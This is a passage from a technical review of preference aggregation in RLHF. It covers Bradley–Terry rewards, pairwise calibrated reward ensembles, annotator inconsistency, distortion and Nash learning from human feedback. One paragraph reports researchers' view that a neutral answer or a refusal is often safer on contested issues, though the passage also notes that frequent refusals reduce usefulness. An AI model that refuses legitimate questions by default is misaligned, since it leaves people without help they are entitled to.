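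In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works well if it fails such basic axioms. They answer that in many datasets each pair of responses gets only one label, so the preference recorded for each pair is unanimous. If each response's score can also be set freely, Bradley–Terry fitting satisfies pairwise majority consistency and ranks first any response that beats all the others. When several annotators label each pair, engineers can get the same guarantees by replacing each pair's labels with the majority's choice before fitting, which amounts to using Copeland's rule.

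This is a weaker defence of RLHF than it first appears. When a pair has one label, the "majority" is one person. If 70% of the population prefers x to y, the label has a 30% chance of ranking y above x, and the axiom then requires the reward to do the same. Xiao and colleagues also allow the reward to give every response its own score. With majority labels and a linear reward, Theorem 3.7 applies again, so unanimity can fail.

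Nasipuri and colleagues provide the most direct test on real data. They add a separate adjustment, called slack, to each response's linear score and look for the smallest total slack that satisfies the axioms. Where majorities form cycles, they drop some majority comparisons but keep all the unanimous ones. Their method needs one linear program, whereas the Copeland-based rule needs up to two million for 2,000 responses. The slack can't be used for new responses because its correct value for them is unknown. A second version therefore also penalises errors in the linear part, which engineers would deploy.

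They tested it on data from Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, a system that drafts statements for groups of people discussing a political question. In each group, five people ranked four statements. With 500 questions and 768 features, a linear Bradley–Terry reward reversed 17.51% of the majority and unanimous preferences, while the new method's linear part reversed 1.39%. Most of the improvement was on pairs where people disagreed. On pairs where all five agreed, the reversal rate fell from 2.24% to 0.44%.

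This comparison warrants caution. When Nasipuri and colleagues reduced the number of features, the Bradley–Terry reward reversed fewer unanimous pairs than their method in five of eight tests, including all four that used 500 questions. With 500 features, for example, it reversed 3.34% and their method 5.07%. They also capped every weight between −1 and 1 and stopped the Bradley–Terry fit after at most 100 steps. The cap hardly affects their method, which requires only tiny gaps between scores, but Hollender and Kraiczy show that limiting the size of weights can by itself cause violations of unanimity, even with one annotator. The tests also measure how well each reward reproduces the comparisons used to fit it, not how well it predicts new ones.

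One can also judge RLHF by how useful the final model is to people on average, rather than by axioms. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 paper, takes this approach, and its results are fairly reassuring. If the responses that annotators compare are typical of what the model produces before RLHF, the trained model can be nearly as useful on average as the best possible one, even when users' preferences differ. If they are not typical, some loss of usefulness is unavoidable, but it is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. However, a model that is very useful on average may still serve a minority badly.

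## Representing disagreement with several reward functions, 2025 and 2026

Every rule in the 2024 paper, including the one that satisfies both axioms, produces one ranking for everybody. In the slides *Towards Pluralistic Alignment*, Micha illustrates the drawback with three annotators. Two rank three responses A, B, C, and the third ranks them B, A, C. A single reward that follows the majority puts A above B and ignores the third annotator's preference for B over A. Micha then replaces it with two rewards, one for each ranking, with weights of 2/3 and 1/3.

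The idea of representing disagreement with several reward functions comes from *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025). Micha and co-authors had asked in 2024 which single reward function is fairest, and now they asked whether there should be only one. This made their work part of pluralistic alignment, which means training AI systems to reflect a range of human values instead of one averaged view.

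Other researchers had already sorted annotators into groups by demographics or past answers and fitted one reward function to each group. Halpern and colleagues object that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree, that preferences shift with context, and that small groups provide little data. Their method needs only the share of annotators who prefer each response, with no record of who gave which answer.

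### Pairwise calibration

An ensemble is a small set of reward functions whose weights add up to 1. It is pairwise calibrated if, for every prompt and every pair of responses, the weight of the rewards that prefer one response equals the share of annotators who prefer it. The calibration error is an average over prompts and pairs of responses from the original model:

error = average of (weight of rewards preferring a − share of annotators preferring a)²

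Suppose 70% of annotators prefer a to b. A single reward that ranks a higher puts all its weight on a, so its error on that pair is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. Two rewards have no error if the one that ranks a higher has a weight of 0.7 and the one that ranks b higher has a weight of 0.3.

A single Bradley–Terry reward can also predict 70%, through the gap between its scores. The definition, however, counts only which response each reward scores higher. This roughly matches the behavior of a model trained so hard that it nearly always gives the higher-scoring response. Gaps also can't express every kind of disagreement. If 70% of people rank three responses x, y, z and 30% rank them z, y, x, every pair splits 70–30. A Bradley–Terry reward that predicts 70% for x over y and for y over z must predict 84% for x over z, because the gaps add up. Two rewards, one for each ranking, match all three pairs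 exactly.

### How many rewards an ensemble needs

For one prompt with m responses, an exactly calibrated ensemble of at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 rewards always exists, which is 46 rewards for ten responses. Theorem 1 shows that finding one is NP-hard even for someone who knows every share, so no method is fast in all cases unless P = NP. The problem is hard because some tables of shares can't come from any population. If everyone prefers x to y and y to z, for instance, nobody with a consistent ranking can prefer z to x. A fast way to find calibrated ensembles would also be a fast way to test whether a table is possible. Halpern and colleagues prove that such a test could be used to solve the classic hard problem of ordering items joined by arrows so that as few arrows as possible point backwards.

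About 1/(4ε) reward functions are enough for approximate calibration with an error of ε, however many annotators or prompts there are (Theorem 2). Picking k annotators at random and giving each one's reward function a weight of 1/k works like an opinion poll. If a share p of the population prefers a, the poll's expected squared error is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some group of k annotators must do at least as well as the average group. An error of 0.01, or a typical miss of 10 percentage points, therefore needs at most 25 reward functions. On a 70–30 pair, three random annotators have an expected error of 0.07, compared with 0.09 for the single reward function.

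A well-calibrated ensemble might still include a reward that most people would find appalling. Halpern and colleagues measure how often each reward disagrees with a random annotator about a random pair. They call a reward an outlier if its disagreement rate exceeds β times the lowest achievable rate plus a margin of (β + 1)√ε. Outliers hold at most 1/(β − 1) of the ensemble's weight (Theorem 3). The proof considers the reward that best matches the ensemble's overall percentages. This reward's average disagreement with the members is low, so members far from it cannot hold much of the weight. Dropping the outliers changes each percentage by no more than the weight removed, so with β = 11 the typical error grows by at most 10 percentage points.

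This guarantee is weak when people disagree a lot. If even the best single reward disagrees with annotators 25% of the time, then no reward can count as an outlier when β is 4 or more, because it would have to disagree more than 100% of the time. When β is below 4, the theorem allows outliers to hold more than a third of the weight. Three of the four datasets in the paper have disagreement of about 25% or more.

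Theorem 4 shows that, with enough data, an ensemble's error on the comparisons used to fit it will be close to its error on new comparisons drawn in the same way. The data needed grows roughly with the number of rewards times a measure of their flexibility, since flexible rewards can match a small dataset by luck. Having few annotators per pair adds some error, because four people can't split 70–30, but on average this error is the same for every ensemble. The bound is very loose. With eight linear rewards of 4,096 features each, it would take nearly 40 million comparisons before the bound excluded any possible error, so tests on new prompts are better evidence.

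### Training and testing an ensemble

Halpern and colleagues build an ensemble by training its reward functions one at a time. Engineers can't build one by asking annotators for their reward functions, because nobody knows those functions.

1. Fit a reward model to the share of annotators who prefer each response, rather than to the majority's choice.
2. For each pair, subtract the ensemble's current share from the annotators' share.
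3. Fit another reward model to these differences, leaving the earlier models unchanged.
4. Recompute all the weights to minimise the error, then return to step 2.

On the 70–30 pair, if the first model prefers a, the remaining difference is −0.3, which pushes the next model towards b. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would then remove the error. The procedure is a heuristic and is not guaranteed to find the best ensemble.

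They trained eight reward models on each of four datasets, starting from Llama-3-8B, a small language model that Meta released in 2024.

| Dataset | Pairs | Judgments per pair | Average size of majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% |

PersonalLLM's judgments come from ten existing reward models, not from people. For each dataset, Halpern and colleagues calculated a floor, the error of an ideal single reward that sides with the majority on every pair. No real reward model would do that well on new prompts. Ensembles of two to four rewards still had lower error than this floor on all four datasets, and the gains from adding rewards tapered off at about six.

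The floor is easier to beat than it sounds. An ensemble of any reward and its exact opposite, weighted equally, predicts 50% for every pair. On a 70–30 pair its error is 0.04, less than half the ideal single reward's 0.09, even though it has learned nothing. This ensemble beats the floor whenever the average majority is below 75%, as it is for MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The results for PersonalLLM and Reddit TL;DR are therefore more informative, though PersonalLLM has no human annotators and Reddit TL;DR is small. A comparison with the percentages predicted by a single Bradley–Terry reward would have been a harder test.

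Halpern and colleagues also checked whether the rewards differ from one another. They had the original model write 100 responses to each of 50 prompts, then ranked the responses using each reward. The rankings were distinct, though less so for Reddit TL;DR. In one of their hand-picked examples, about the most difficult sport, two of the first five rewards selected the same answer, on skating, skiing and BASE jumping, while another selected an answer that included chess. On whether the Bible is based on facts, all five selected cautious answers that differed mainly in emphasis and length. The ensemble may capture differences in style as much as in values.

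They did not train a language model on each reward, and re-ranking samples is only a stand-in for doing so. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) warn in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* that predicting preferences accurately does not always lead to the behaviour people want. Their method also learns from anonymous comparisons, and they used it to train policies, but these were for simulated tasks such as driving and aimed to adapt to one user at a time.

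### What to do with several models

Engineers who trained one language model per reward would still have to decide which model answers a given user. Halpern and colleagues describe three options. The system can show answers from all the models or merge them into a consensus statement. It can choose the model that best fits a preference the user has stated. Or it can pick a model at random according to the weights, which they think would suit creative work, where models trained on one reward tend to produce repetitive output.

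In the 70–30 case, a model that always gives answer a pleases 70% of users. Sampling by weight gives users in the majority their preferred answer 70% of the time and users in the minority theirs 30% of the time. The minority gains, but the average share of users who get the answer they prefer falls to 58%. Letting users choose could satisfy everybody, provided they know what they want and can say so.

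Sampling may not require several models. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, including Procaccia, 2026) studies random dictatorship, in which a lottery picks one person and the system follows that person's preferences. If the system chooses between two options at a time and people value options by a weighted sum of known features, a single model can give everyone the same expected benefit as the lottery, or come arbitrarily close.

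Halpern and colleagues want a small ensemble partly for social reasons. A separate model for each user could create echo chambers by reinforcing what that user already believes, whereas a few models offer variety without tailoring answers to individuals. This is plausible, but the paper does not test it. A user who always picks the model closest to their own views could still end up in an echo chamber shared with many others.

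On highly contested or sensitive issues, they say that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reproducing the population's split. They add that neutral-looking answers can have a hidden slant, and that frequent refusals make a model less useful. This advice is sensible, but it limits the method by setting aside some of the questions on which people's values differ most.

### What comparisons can't reveal

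Many different populations can produce the same pairwise percentages. Suppose half the people in one town rank three responses x, y, z and the other half rank them z, y, x. In another town, half rank them y, x, z and half z, x, y. Every pair splits 50–50 in both towns, so an ensemble that is perfectly calibrated for one is perfectly calibrated for the other. But y is the favourite of half the people in the second town and of nobody in the first. An ensemble built from the first town's rankings would offer the second town only x and z as top answers, leaving out the favourite of half its people.

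Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that overcoming it would take richer data, such as full rankings or a choice of the best of several responses. In this example, linking two answers from the same person would be enough, because everyone in the first town who prefers x to y also prefers y to z, and nobody in the second town does.

It is also unclear how many of the answers express real preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (first titled *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*) that researchers should settle this before deciding how to combine the answers. Surveys have long shown that people answer questions even when they have no opinion, or make one up on the spot. In one dataset, an annotator rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out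 of 100 on three occasions. Across that dataset, when an annotator rated near-identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points in about a fifth of cases. In a second dataset, which rated how harmful prompts are, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

Annotator error is a serious problem for pairwise calibration, which treats every disagreement as worth preserving. If the annotators all agree but click the wrong button 30% of the time, an ensemble with a weight of 0.7 on their shared reward and 0.3 on its opposite is perfectly calibrated. If a system sampled by weight, 30% of its answers would come from a model trained to give the worst answers. Theorem 3 would not guarantee a well-calibrated ensemble that excludes the opposite reward, because even the best reward disagrees with 30% of clicks.

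Real annotators are probably not that careless. Ghafouri and colleagues studied ratings rather than choices between two responses, and they accept that preferences are likely to be stable when one response is clearly better. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that annotators' judgments in HelpSteer2 and MultiPref often form clusters or opposing camps instead of varying slightly around an average. This is some evidence that their disagreement is not pure noise, though annotators can also form camps because they understand a word like "helpful" differently. One person's priorities may also conflict, and Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, question the assumption that people can always answer comparisons decisively.

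### The 2026 survey and a rival approach

The June 2026 survey by Halpern, Micha and four colleagues describes alignment as a series of design choices. Developers decide what to ask people, how to combine the answers, how to extend the result to responses nobody has judged, and how to turn that result into a model's behaviour. An ensemble changes how developers combine the answers, but problems can arise at any step.

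One such problem comes from near-duplicate responses. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a to b, so a has the higher score. Now add a slightly worse copy of b, which everyone ranks just below b. Response a still beats each rival 60% of the time, but b beats a 40% of the time and its copy 100% of the time, an average of 70%. If each response can take any score, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks responses by these averages, so b overtakes a although no annotator's preferences have changed. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, who also co-wrote the survey, fix this by giving less weight to responses that have many close neighbours. Like the clustering work, this requires choosing how to measure closeness.

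Comparisons also hide how strongly people feel. If 60 people slightly prefer a and 40 strongly prefer b, then b may be better on average, but the data show only a 60–40 split. The survey measures the resulting loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average benefit to the average benefit the trained model delivers. Distortion can be large when people reliably pick the response they value more, because mild and strong preferences then produce the same choices. Under some assumptions, two comparisons per annotator can reveal much more about the strength of preferences, and response times may also help show it.

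Nash learning from human feedback does not use reward scores, but trains a model so that no other model's responses would be preferred to its own more than half the time. In the 23-voter election, where the majorities form a cycle, the ideal policy gives B 64% of the time, A 27% and C 9%. A single randomised model can thus reflect a disagreement that one ranking would hide, and Halpern and colleagues report that the method's worst-case distortion is about as low as anonymous comparisons allow. But the model needs to randomise only when no response beats all the others head to head. If people were split 70–30 between two responses, it would always give the majority's choice, unless a penalty for drifting from the original model prevented this. A calibrated ensemble sampled by weight would give the minority's choice 30% of the time.
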